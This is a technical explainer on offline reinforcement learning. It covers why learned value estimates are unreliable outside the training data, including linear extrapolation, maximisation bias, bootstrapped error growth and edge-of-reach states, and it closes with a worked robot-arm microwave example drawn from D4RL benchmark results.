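# Unreliable value estimates outside the training data, and how density models and value-network designs limit them

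## Value functions learned from a fixed dataset

A value function predicts the reward that an agent will collect from a given situation onwards. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, depends on these predictions because they let an agent choose its next action based on rewards that may come much later. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns the value function from a fixed dataset of past experience and collects no new experience during training. The predictions are usually reliable for situations that resemble the dataset, but they can be badly wrong elsewhere. An agent that seeks the highest predicted reward will therefore also seek situations whose reward is overestimated.

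Engineers can limit the harm from unreliable value estimates in two ways. They can fit a density model to the training data to estimate how similar a situation is to that data, then penalise or block dissimilar situations. They can also change the mathematical form of the value network so that it is less likely to produce high values far from the data, or cannot produce them at all.

### States, rewards and values

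At each step the agent is in a state s, such as a board position or the joint angles of a robot. It takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a next state s′. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. Chang, Gupta and Gupta (2022), in *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-Only Experience*, use a 6 × 6 grid whose 36 squares are the states. The actions are moves in eight directions, including diagonals. The agent starts in the top left corner. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom right corner, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move.

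The return is the total reward of a run, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 50 steps away contributes 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6, to the value. At γ = 0.9, the same reward contributes about 0.005, so γ determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks.

V(s) is the expected return from state s under some policy, and Q(s,a) is the same expectation after first taking action a. Both values depend on the policy. Five diagonal moves cross the grid, so the starting square is worth γ⁴ under the best policy, about 0.96 at γ = 0.99, and less under a policy that wanders. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), is the standard reference for these definitions in the offline setting, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) covers the whole field at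 book length.

How does a network come to estimate Q? Most methods exploit a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of whatever comes next. For each recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), the algorithm computes a target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ in state s′. It then adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between Q(s,a) and the target. In the grid, the move into the goal corner has a target of 1, because the episode ends there. A move that leads to a square next to the corner then has a target of 0.99, and the values spread backwards from the reward in this way.

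The Q in the target is itself an estimate, from the same network or a slightly older copy of it. Training one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping. Taking a maximum over all actions is impractical when actions are continuous, so many systems train a separate policy network and use that network's output as the action in the target. This arrangement is called actor-critic, and the critic is the network that estimates the values.

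### The ceiling on true values

Bounded rewards imply bounded values. If every reward lies between 0 and r_max, the best conceivable future pays r_max at every step for ever, and its return is a geometric series:

r_max (1 + γ + γ² + …) = r_max / (1 − γ)

*Accelerated Policy Gradient* (2023) gives a short proof that V and Q stay within this limit for every policy. Similarly, *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) notes that if no reward is below r_min, no value is below r_min/(1 − γ).

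With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the ceiling on value is 100, so a critic that outputs 250 must be wrong, and we can tell this without more data. In many tasks the true ceiling is much lower. The grid gives a reward of 1 only once, so no state can be worth more than 1, and an estimate of 3 must be wrong even though it is far below 100. Theoretical work often assumes the limit. *A Tutorial* (2025), for example, considers only candidate functions with outputs between 0 and a maximum V_max. A neural network with a linear output has no such restriction. Comparing estimates with the ceiling also detects only those that exceed it, so it would miss an estimate of 0.9 for a grid square whose true value is 0.

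### Learning without new experience

In ordinary (online) reinforcement learning, the agent acts, records what happened, updates its estimates and acts again. In offline learning, the algorithm must learn the best policy it can from a fixed set of transitions, without acting. The policy or mixture of policies that produced the data is called the behaviour policy. It may be a physician's treatment decisions, a hand-written controller or an earlier version of the agent, and often nobody knows its exact form.

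Learning from a fixed dataset is most attractive where trial and error is dangerous or expensive. Levine and colleagues give medical treatment, dialogue with customers and robotic manipulation as examples. They also describe QT-Opt, a Q-learning system that grasps objects using camera images. It learned to do this from about 500,000 logged attempts, but further online practice improved it considerably.

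If the critic overrates an action, an online agent tries it, receives a lower reward than predicted, and lowers the estimate at the next update. An offline learner gets no such correction. Yet to improve on the data, it has to evaluate courses of action that differ from the recorded ones. If it only repeated the behaviour policy, it would not need values, because imitation would be enough.

### Unseen actions and unfamiliar states

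An input can lie outside the data in two ways, and they do harm at different times.

The grid has an example of an unseen action in a familiar state. In the starting square, the behaviour policy of Chang and colleagues moves right half the time and down half the time, so it never moves diagonally. Diagonal moves occur elsewhere in the dataset, but the combination of a diagonal move with this state is out-of-distribution. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025) stress the role of this combination in their definition in *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL*. When a recorded transition leads back into the starting square, its Bellman target contains a maximum over all eight actions there, including six that were never recorded in that square. If the critic's estimate for one of the six is too high and exceeds the other estimates, the maximum selects it and the error enters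 the target.

Unseen actions therefore corrupt training itself. *SMAC* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the inflated target raises the Q-value and the policy then favours the overrated action even more. SARSA avoids the problem at this stage by using the action recorded at s′ in the target, but the critic then estimates the value of the behaviour policy, which may be mediocre, rather than that of the best policy.

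Unfamiliar states mostly cause harm after training, when the finished policy runs. The standard updates evaluate the critic only at states in the dataset, so a shift in the states does not affect training, as Levine and colleagues point out. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines an out-of-distribution state as one that the learned policy reaches with positive probability in the test environment but that has zero density in the dataset. The policy can reach such a state through an unseen action, an unusual starting position, a random transition, or an outside disturbance such as wind or a person bumping the robot. The policy has not been trained on such states, so its behaviour there is arbitrary and can carry it further from the data.

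The amount of work on unseen actions makes their practical importance relative to unfamiliar states seem more settled than it is. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) varied the amount of data for value learning and for policy learning across eight environments. They concluded that existing methods often already choose near-optimal actions on states like those in the dataset, and that policy accuracy on new states at test time frequently limits performance. This finding concerns policies more than critics, but it is evidence against treating unfamiliar states as a side issue.

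An agent can sometimes encounter unfamiliar states during training as well as at test time. Some methods learn a simulator from the data and train the policy on simulated states, which may differ from those in the data. Others use a finished value function as a reward in a second round of training, during which the agent can reach states well outside the original data.

### What a density model is

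A density model is fitted to the dataset and scores how likely a state or action is under the data distribution. In the grid, the number of visits to each square divided by the total number of visits is a simple density model. Joint angles and camera images almost never repeat exactly, so counting them is useless. The model has to generalise, giving high scores where recorded points are close together and low scores where they are sparse or absent. It can describe states, or actions given a state. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) trains one of each, using diffusion models, which are networks that learn to restore examples corrupted by random noise. A density model has no information about reward, so a low score shows that a state is unfamiliar but not whether it is bad.

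### How a value function steers behaviour

A value function affects behaviour only through a procedure that uses its estimates. The three main procedures all favour high estimates, and none can distinguish correct ones from incorrect ones.

Most offline methods train a policy to choose actions that the critic, Q, scores highly at each state in the dataset. If Q has a false peak at an unseen action, training moves the policy towards it. Every common method that Park and colleagues compare therefore also keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy. One imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with high values. Another maximises Q directly, minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. A third samples several actions from an imitation of the behaviour policy and takes the one with the highest Q.

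An agent can also skip the policy and choose among predicted next states. A model predicts where each of a set of ready-made controllers would take the agent, and the agent runs the controller whose predicted state has the highest V. Chang and colleagues used this method for a simulated robot finding its way through a scanned building with one near goal and one far goal. They measured success weighted by path efficiency, with a maximum score of 1. The robot scored 0.53 with values that reflected only the behaviour policy, which often went to the far goal, and 0.82 with values from their own method, which infers the missing action labels before running Q-learning.

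Finally, the value function can become part of the reward for further training. Many tasks pay nothing until the very end, and a learner may never stumble on the payoff. Adding the change in value to each step gives it something to follow:

r′ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

A step towards the goal now earns a small bonus, and a step away brings a penalty. But suppose V is 0.6 at the agent's current state and the network wrongly outputs 5 for some unfamiliar state. Moving there earns a bonus of 4.4, in a task whose only actual reward is 1. The agent interacts with the environment during this phase, but V is not updated after the offline training, so the error remains.

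### The D4RL benchmark

Much of the evidence on safeguards comes from D4RL, a collection of tasks that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) released as a common test for offline methods. Each task pairs a training dataset with a simulator in which researchers run the finished policy. Four groups of tasks matter most for the work on value errors.

| Group | Task | Data | Meaning of a score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
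| MuJoCo locomotion | Make a simulated hopper, two-legged walker or "half-cheetah" run | About 100,000 to 2 million transitions from policies of varying skill | An agent trained online with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm |
| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot through a maze to a goal | 1 million transitions per dataset, from a controller following waypoints | Estimated maximum score |
| Adroit | Hammer a nail, open a door, twirl a pen or move a ball with a robotic hand | 25 human demonstrations per task, or up to 1 million transitions including trained policies | A policy that imitates human demonstrations, then improves by reinforcement learning |
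| FrankaKitchen | Bring a microwave, kettle and other objects into a required arrangement with a robot arm | Human demonstrations, 3,680 or 136,950 transitions | Estimated maximum score |

The datasets differ in ways that affect value learning. One of the FrankaKitchen sets contains no complete solution, so a method must join pieces of different demonstrations to succeed. The locomotion sets range from runs of a random policy to an equal mixture of expert and weaker runs.

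Rewards in these tasks come in very different units, so researchers report a normalised score:

100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert, as defined in the last column of the table, gets 100. Returns are undiscounted. For the half-cheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a random return of −280.18 and an expert return of 12,135.0. In the original D4RL tests, conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of unseen actions, earned a return of 5,232.1 after training on the "medium" dataset, which was generated by a half-trained policy. Subtracting the random return from both this return and the expert's gives a score of 5,512.28 / 12,415.18 × 100, or 44.4. In AntMaze, the score is the percentage of episodes in which the robot reaches the goal.

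In the same tests, soft actor-critic run offline with no safeguard scored −4.3 on the half-cheetah's medium dataset, worse than random actions, while plain imitation of the same data scored 36.1. On the dataset from a random policy, soft actor-critic scored 30.5 and imitation scored 2.1. This fits the explanation that unseen actions cause the value errors, since random behaviour covers a wide range of actions and leaves fewer whose values the critic must estimate without data. These scores are averages over only three training runs, but the differences are large.

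D4RL scores can exceed 100, and imitation reached 111.9 on the hopper's mixture of medium and expert data. Park and colleagues describe the locomotion tasks as relatively simple and saturated, so a gain of a point or two there means little. The score also measures the policy's return, not the accuracy of its critic, so a strongly constrained policy can score well even when the value estimates are poor. Fu and colleagues themselves noted that researchers who tune a method's settings by running it in the simulator are using information that a truly offline user would not have. They therefore named some tasks for tuning and reserved others for the final measurement.

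## Why value estimates go wrong away from the data

Training constrains a critic's value estimates only at the inputs in the dataset. Elsewhere, the estimates depend on how the network generalizes. The resulting errors do harm because the agent favors actions whose values are overestimated, bootstrapping spreads the errors to estimates for other states, and under some conditions each training step makes them larger.

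### Linear extrapolation

Most critics are networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive output, the network is a linear function of its input. Along a straight path away from the data, every unit eventually stops switching, and from there on the network's output changes at a constant rate.

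Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation, so the predictions became linear almost immediately outside that range. The researchers also proved that, for two-layer networks, the slope in any direction from the origin approaches a constant, and the difference shrinks like 1/t at distance t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitesimally small training steps, but experiments with various widths, depths and learning rates gave the same pattern.

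An upward trend at the edge of the data therefore continues. Suppose the state is a single number x, the dataset covers x from 0 to 1, and the critic outputs 1 at x = 1 with a slope of 0.5. At x = 5 it outputs

1 + 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 3

In the grid task, where no state is worth more than 1, such an estimate would be at least 2 too high. A downward slope would make the estimate too low, which usually does less harm because the agent avoids those states. But a robot's state has many dimensions, and an upward slope in one direction is enough to attract the agent.

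Xu and colleagues also found that extrapolation succeeds only when the true function is close to linear along directions away from the origin and the training data cover enough directions. Value functions rarely meet these conditions. When rewards are bounded, the true values are bounded too, so a linear estimate with any slope eventually reaches an impossible value. Physical limits on joint angles and actions restrict how far the agent can follow the slope, but the estimate can be badly wrong well before the agent reaches those limits.

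The evidence is less clear for images and text. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data, such as noisy photographs and sketches. The predictions moved towards a constant close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. With a squared-error loss, that best guess is the average training target. The internal signals from unfamiliar inputs shrank in the later layers, so the network's constant terms determined the output.

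This is only partly reassuring. These networks learned from fixed labels, whereas a critic's targets depend on its own estimates. The outputs also failed to drift towards a constant in some cases, including on adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead the network. An agent that maximises a critic's output searches for inputs in a similar way. Even an average value can be too high. If the average in the dataset is 0.6, a dead end that the critic has never seen may also get about 0.6.

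### Maximisation selects errors

Errors that average zero still cause overestimation if the agent chooses the action with the highest estimate. If ten actions have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by about 1.5 on average. The excess is about 0.6 with two actions and about 2.5 with a hundred. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this bias in offline learning as a case of the "optimizer's curse", a term from decision analysis for the bias that affects anyone who picks the option with the highest of several uncertain estimates and then believes that estimate.

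The bias is worse when some estimates are much less accurate than others. In the starting square of the grid, the dataset contains two of the eight actions. Suppose all eight have the same true value, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the two recorded actions and 1 for the other six. The maximum then falls on an unrecorded action about 98% of the time, and the chosen estimate is about 1.3 too high on average. Even if the critic were accurate on every action in the dataset, the target would be almost the same.

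A policy network trained on continuous actions searches in the same way, and it has far more than ten candidates to choose from.

Double Q-learning, a standard correction for overestimation in online learning, uses one network to choose an action and another to estimate its value. If the two networks' errors are independent, the second doesn't tend to overrate the first one's choice. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, tested this correction on recorded Atari games, using progressively smaller parts of the dataset. It still overestimated severely, especially with little data, and they concluded that extrapolation was the larger source of error. The correction probably falls short because the two networks learn from the same data and tend to extend the same upward slopes, so their errors at unseen actions are far from independent.

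### Bootstrapping spreads errors

Each Bellman target contains another value estimate, so it inherits that estimate's error. If every update (or "backup") also adds a new error ε, the total error e satisfies

e = ε + γe, so e = ε / (1 − γ)

A discount factor high enough for the agent to plan far ahead also lets errors from distant steps accumulate. An error of 0.1 per backup grows to 10 at γ = 0.99, but only to 1 at γ = 0.9.

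In the ten-action example, each maximisation adds about 1.54 to the next state's value, which discounting reduces to 1.52 in the target. The total error is then 1.52 / 0.01, or about 152, which is more than the highest possible true value of 100 for rewards between 0 and 1. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes an equally large error at every future step. The new error is small when the maximum falls on a well-recorded action.

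An error in one state's value estimate also spreads to earlier states. At a state k steps earlier, the error is multiplied by γᵏ, so with γ = 0.99, 90% of it remains 10 steps back and 37% remains 100 steps back. An error at a state the agent has never visited can therefore distort the values of many states it has visited.

All of these totals are finite. Yet offline critics sometimes produce values in the millions that keep growing until they overflow. A fixed error per backup cannot explain this, so the error must grow with the estimates.

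### Self-excitation

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, attribute the runaway growth to how a network generalises. The network uses the same weights for all inputs, so a training step that changes its output for one input also changes its output for others. What they call self-excitation occurs when a step towards a target raises the target more than the prediction, which widens the gap and makes the next step larger.

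The neural tangent kernel measures the effect. For a network f, it is

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists the derivatives of the output at x with respect to every weight. A large kernel value means that training at x strongly changes the output at x′. The simplest example is f(x) = wx, with one weight w. The derivative at x is x itself, so k(x, x′) = xx′. A step that raises the output at x = 1 by 0.1 raises it at x = 5 by 0.5.

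The condition for divergence follows in a few lines. Let X be the recorded state-action pairs and r their rewards. Let X* be the next states, each paired with the action that the critic currently rates highest there. The errors that training tries to remove are

u = f(X) − r − γf(X*)

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η treats the target as fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce u. Write G(X,X) for the table of kernel values between recorded pairs, and G(X*,X) for the table between next pairs and recorded pairs. For a small step, the outputs change as follows:

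- f(X) changes by −ηG(X,X)u
- f(X*) changes by −ηG(X*,X)u

The second change is a side effect, because the algorithm intended to move only f(X). Putting both changes into the definition of u gives the new error:

u_new = u − ηG(X,X)u + ηγG(X*,X)u = (I + ηA)u

A = γG(X*,X) − G(X,X)

Here I is the identity matrix. The term −G(X,X) pulls the predictions towards their targets, and γG(X*,X) moves the targets. Along an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the error by 1 + ηλ. For small η, this factor has magnitude greater than 1 when λ has a positive real part, so training diverges if A has any such eigenvalue. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure (SEEM).

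With one recorded sample x and one next pair x*, A is just a number. Yue and colleagues computed the kernel for a two-layer ReLU network with two inputs. A change in the prediction at the point (0.1, 0.2) changed the prediction at the distant point (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. Set G(x,x) to 1 and G(x*,x) to 4.5. At γ = 0.99,

A = 0.99 × 4.5 − 1 = 3.455

Suppose the prediction is 0, the target is 1 and η is 0.01. One step raises the prediction by 0.01. It also raises the value at x* by 0.045, and therefore the target by 0.0446. The gap grows from 1 to about 1.035, and at this rate it doubles about every 20 steps. The gap would shrink only if the kernel ratio were below 1/γ, which is about 1.01 here. With a ratio of 4.5, γ would have to be below 0.22, which would give very little weight to future rewards.

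The ratio can be so large because of linear extrapolation. When the output far from the data is a straight line, a slight change in slope changes the output in proportion to distance. Yue and colleagues proved that, for a two-layer ReLU network, the kernel between x and a point λ times as far from the origin grows in proportion to λ. Layer normalisation keeps this kernel bounded, which is one reason it can stabilise a critic.

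The formula for A also shows what training needs in order to be stable:

- If the next pairs are close to the recorded ones, G(X*,X) is nearly equal to G(X,X). A is then roughly −(1 − γ)G(X,X), which has no positive eigenvalues.
- If the critic is a table with a separate entry for each pair, an update at one entry leaves the others alone. G(X*,X) is then 0 wherever the next pairs are not themselves in the data.
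- If the targets are fixed labels, the first term disappears. Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *AdamO*, give this as the reason why such collapses are much less common in supervised learning.

Value estimates therefore diverge only when training combines another policy's data, a network that generalises, and bootstrapping. Researchers have long called this combination the "deadly triad".

The equation allows errors to diverge downwards as well as upwards. In practice, taking the maximum makes upward growth more likely, because an action whose value is falling soon stops being the highest-rated one. In the D4RL tasks, Yue and colleagues found that when values diverged, the chosen actions moved almost to the limits of the permitted range, while the recorded actions were well inside it. The critic was then being trained towards its own estimates for actions near those limits.

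### Predicting the step at which training collapses

In this theory, the error would grow exponentially if A stayed the same, but larger weights also make the kernel larger, so the error grows faster and reaches infinity after a finite number of steps. For a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, Yue and colleagues derived that the inverse of the error should fall linearly with the number of training steps, reaching zero at the step where training collapses.

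They tested this on a toy task in which an agent moves around a plane in steps of 0.01, choosing among eight directions. Every reward was 0, so every true value was 0 and any other output was pure error. The dataset held 100 random state-action pairs, and the critic had 200 hidden units. They fitted a line to the inverse error between steps 450 and 500:

1/‖u‖ ≈ 0.87 − 0.00144t

where ‖u‖ is the overall size of the error and t is the training step. The line reaches zero at about step 605. It implies an error of only about 7 at step 500, which rises to well over 100 by step 600. They continued training, and the network collapsed at step 605, when its weights and outputs stopped being valid numbers. The prediction came more than 100 steps ahead, though on a much simpler problem than robot control.

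On D4RL, the explosion under plain gradient descent was too fast to capture in this way. Most practical systems use the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's step. The theory predicts slower growth under Adam, where the values of an L-layer critic should rise roughly as the L-th power of the number of steps. The values of three-layer critics on D4RL grew roughly as the cube of the number of steps. When Yue and colleagues varied γ, a positive SEEM also coincided with the runs whose estimates eventually passed one million.

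Several assumptions limit how far these results carry over:

- The derivation requires the highest-rated actions to stop changing and the kernel to keep the same proportions. Both settled down in the D4RL runs, but Yue and colleagues say that they do not fully understand why.
- It assumes an infinitesimally small learning rate and leaves out policy constraints.
- It computes each target from the current critic. Most practical algorithms use a slowly moving average of past critics instead, which delays the feedback.

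*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) criticizes kernel theory more broadly because its assumptions normally do not match common reinforcement-learning practice. We should therefore not expect the theory to predict the exact step at which a production system will fail. The evidence for the mechanism itself is stronger. With only 1% of the locomotion data, Yue and colleagues saw values diverge in all the offline algorithms they tested, including those that keep the policy near the recorded actions.

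Qiao and colleagues later derived a similar rule for Adam, again with the kernel and policy frozen. The error shrinks if and only if every eigenvalue of a larger matrix, which also accounts for Adam's momentum, has size below 1. They tracked the size of the largest eigenvalue while training TD3+BC, which adds imitation of the recorded actions to an actor-critic method. It stayed below 1 on a walker dataset, where training was stable. On the human demonstrations of pen twirling, it rose above 1 and the critic's loss exploded.

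### The edge-of-reach problem

Model-based methods appear to address this problem. They learn a simulator, or dynamics model, from the dataset and let the agent try unrecorded actions in it. If the critic overrates an action, the simulated result is worse than estimated, and the critic can correct its estimate. These methods usually start from a recorded state, simulate k steps under the current policy and add the resulting transitions to the training data. Because the simulator's errors accumulate, engineers keep these rollouts short, often between one and five steps.

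Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that short rollouts create a new set of uncorrected values. For example, in a line of numbered squares, the dataset might cover squares 0 to 5, with an agent that moves one square at a time and rollouts that last three steps. The agent can then reach square 8, but only on its last step. The move from 7 to 8 enters the training data, so the target for square 7 uses the critic's value for square 8. But no simulated step starts from square 8, so nothing corrects that value. If it is too high, the error spreads to square 7 and then to square 6, and the policy starts heading for square 8.

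Sims and colleagues define an edge-of-reach state as one that some policy can reach at simulated step k but none can reach earlier. Errors in the value estimates at these states shrink little as they propagate back to earlier states. With five-step rollouts and γ = 0.99, 96% of an error at the last simulated state reaches the first.

The standard explanation for failures of model-based methods had been errors in the simulator, so many methods subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the simulator is uncertain. If that explanation were complete, a better simulator should give better results. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned simulator with the true environment while keeping the short rollouts. With no uncertainty, the penalties were zero and all methods of this type became the same algorithm. The comparison below gives normalised D4RL scores for MOBILE, one of the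 strongest such methods, and RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning), Sims and colleagues' own remedy.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned simulator | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned simulator | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
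| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With perfect dynamics, MOBILE collapsed on most of the hopper and walker datasets, though its performance fell much less on half-cheetah. The simulator had no errors in these runs, so simulator errors cannot have caused the collapses. Sims and colleagues also checked the rewards in runs with a learned simulator and no uncertainty penalty, where the value estimates exploded. Justifying those estimates would have taken simulated rewards of around 100 million, but the rewards stayed below 10. The uncertainty penalties had apparently been suppressing edge-of-reach errors by accident, because the simulator tends to be least certain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states are also more common.

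A smaller experiment tested the cause directly. An agent moved around a plane with known dynamics, starting from a central square, and trained on 10-step rollouts instead of full 30-step episodes. Its performance improved at first, but after about 25 passes of training the policy began to drift towards untried actions, and after about 160 it was reaching edge-of-reach states. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point at the edge regardless of the rewards. Sims and colleagues then repeated the training with the correct values inserted at edge-of-reach states only. This changed the values at 0.4% of the states over the course of training and eliminated the collapse.

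Correct values are not available in a real problem, so RAVL trains several critics and uses the lowest estimate in every target:

r + γ min Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

where the minimum runs over the critics Q₁ to Q_N and π(s′) is the policy's action. The critics start from different random weights. Training brings them together at states it updates, but at edge-of-reach states they can continue to disagree. The earlier calculation for the maximum now works in reverse. If ten critics have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest is about 1.5 too low on average. At a familiar state with a standard deviation of 0.05, the reduction is only 0.08. Most of the D4RL runs used ten critics.

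Taking the minimum helps only if the critics disagree. If all ten overestimate a state by about 5, their minimum is still far too high, so RAVL adds a training term that encourages them to differ. Sims and colleagues retuned the strength of this term for the true dynamics. They could not do the same for MOBILE, because its penalty with those dynamics was zero at any strength. RAVL does not address errors in the simulator itself. These are small on the standard benchmarks, but a method for a less predictable environment might need an uncertainty penalty as well.

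Longer rollouts are another remedy. After H simulated steps, the target consists of H simulated rewards plus a value estimate multiplied by γᴴ. At γ = 0.99, the estimate's weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.37 after 100 and 0.08 after 250. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) let each rollout continue until the simulator's uncertainty exceeded the highest level found in the dataset. Many rollouts ran for 64 to 512 steps, and the average score on twelve locomotion datasets was 80.1 with no penalty. When they stopped rollouts at the 90th percentile of uncertainty, the average fell to 22.5 and the critic severely overestimated values.

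*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) explains that short rollouts accumulate errors from repeated bootstrapping, while long ones accumulate errors from the simulator. Long rollouts are a poor choice where the simulator is hard to learn. In the AntMaze tasks, Ni and colleagues' method averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best model-based method they compared. On the hopper's medium dataset, their method scored 54.2 without an uncertainty penalty and 105.8 with one.

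### Errors during training and errors at test time

An overestimate can corrupt training only if it enters a target. Gulcehre and colleagues kept unseen actions out of the targets by computing them from the recorded next actions, as SARSA does. The agent picks the highest-valued action only after training. On the reduced Atari datasets, this method overestimated values far less than double Q-learning did.

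Removing the feedback stopped errors from spreading, but it did not correct the value estimates for unseen actions, because the critic was never trained on those actions. The final choice of action still depends on comparing these estimates with those for recorded actions. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore added a training term that pushes the estimates for unseen actions below those for recorded ones, with more weight on successful episodes. This term gave a further large improvement on Atari.

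The same is true of states. If an engineer trains V(s) on recorded transitions, the matrix A contains kernel values only for recorded states. Training can converge with a small loss and sensible values throughout the dataset, and the critic can still output 3 at x = 5. A second round of training that rewards increases in V would then draw the agent towards that state.

Edge-of-reach states show that unfamiliar states can sometimes cause problems earlier. In ordinary offline learning from complete episodes, almost every next state also appears as a starting state, so its own value gets updated. With short rollouts, some states appear only at the end of a rollout and never get these updates. The same would happen with a real dataset made of fragments that don't record what happened next.

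The two kinds of failure need different checks. Rising values and a growing loss are good evidence of divergence during training, and engineers can monitor both without interacting with the environment. A stable loss doesn't show whether the estimates for new states are accurate, because the loss is computed only on recorded states. To find those errors, engineers have to evaluate the critic on inputs outside the dataset, or run the policy and compare the predicted returns with the actual ones.

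## A worked case of a robot arm opening a microwave

Chang and colleagues trained an agent in a simulated kitchen and gave it a bonus whenever a learned value estimate, V, increased. The agent did poorly when nothing limited V outside the training data. They then tested two safeguards on the same task, a density model and a different form of value network.

The task is to open a microwave door with a robot arm. The reward is 1 when the door has turned by about 0.7 radians (40 degrees) and 0 otherwise. The arm starts away from the handle, so an agent that explores at random is unlikely to ever receive the reward.

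The data are human demonstrations from the "partial" FrankaKitchen dataset in D4RL. Chang and colleagues discarded the recorded actions because they wanted a method that could learn from video, or from a robot with a different body. Each state consists of 24 numbers, including the position of the end-effector (the end of the arm), the angle of the microwave door and the position of the kettle. Chang and colleagues used the end-effector's position instead of the joint angles, which let them later use the same V to train a simple hook.

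### Learning values without recorded actions

Q-learning takes a maximum over actions, so it needs to know which action led to each transition. If every transition has the same label, there is only one option to maximise over, and the result is the value of the behaviour policy. Latent Action Q-learning (LAQ) invents the missing labels:

1. A network predicts the next state from the current state and one of a fixed number of invented actions, called latent actions. There are 64 in the kitchen. For each recorded transition, the algorithm finds the latent action that gives the best prediction, and trains the network to predict better with that one. Transitions with similar effects tend to end up with the same label.
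2. Ordinary Q-learning runs on the labelled data. V(s) is the highest Q-value over the latent actions. In the kitchen, Q-learning used only the eight most common ones.
3. A new agent trains by interacting with the environment, and V provides part of its reward.

The invented labels don't have to match the real actions one to one. Chang and colleagues proved that the optimal V stays the same if the labels are a refinement of the real actions, meaning that in every state, each label has exactly the effect of some real action, and each real action has at least one label with its effect. In the 6 × 6 grid, they split every real action at random into four labels, and Q-learning still recovered the optimal values. It did not recover them when they replaced the label with a random action half the time.

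The kitchen labels are less clearly a refinement. A network that predicted the real action from the state and the latent action had a mean squared error of 0.014, compared with 0.015 when all transitions shared one label. The values were still in a sensible order. Their rank correlation with a hand-made reference, based on the door's angle and the arm's distance from the handle, was 0.905, compared with 0.858 with a single label. Both correlations are the 95th percentile over the course of training, so they describe V near its best.

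A rank correlation also compares only the order of states. If the network outputs 8 for the best state when the value should be 1, the ranking stays the same, but the agent's bonus changes because it depends on the size of the difference.

### How much a false peak is worth

The reward for the new agent is

r′ = 5r + V(s′) − V(s)

V comes from the original reward of 1, so its true values lie between 0 and 1. Chang and colleagues multiplied the task reward by five so that it would dominate once the agent began to succeed. They warned that the best policy under r′ may lead the agent to states where V is spuriously high, but did not calculate how strong this effect is. This report's calculation below uses their formula as printed and assumes that the episode ends when the door opens.

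Over a long run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses are

[V(s₁) − V(s₀)] + γ[V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + γ²[V(s₃) − V(s₂)] + …

Every value after the first appears twice. V(s₁), for example, counts once in full when the agent arrives and is subtracted with weight γ when the agent moves on. Collecting the terms gives

−V(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹V(s_t)

where the sum runs over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent can't change V(s₀). The weights in the second part add up to 1, so it is a weighted average of V over the states that the agent visits. The formula therefore rewards the agent for staying where V is high.

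Suppose that γ is 0.99 and V is 0 at the start. Ten steps away is an unfamiliar state where the network wrongly outputs 8. The microwave takes 50 steps to open. The two plans are worth:

- Go to the false peak and stay there: 8 × 0.99⁹ = 7.31
- Open the microwave: 5 × 0.99⁴⁹ = 3.06, plus the bonuses on the way

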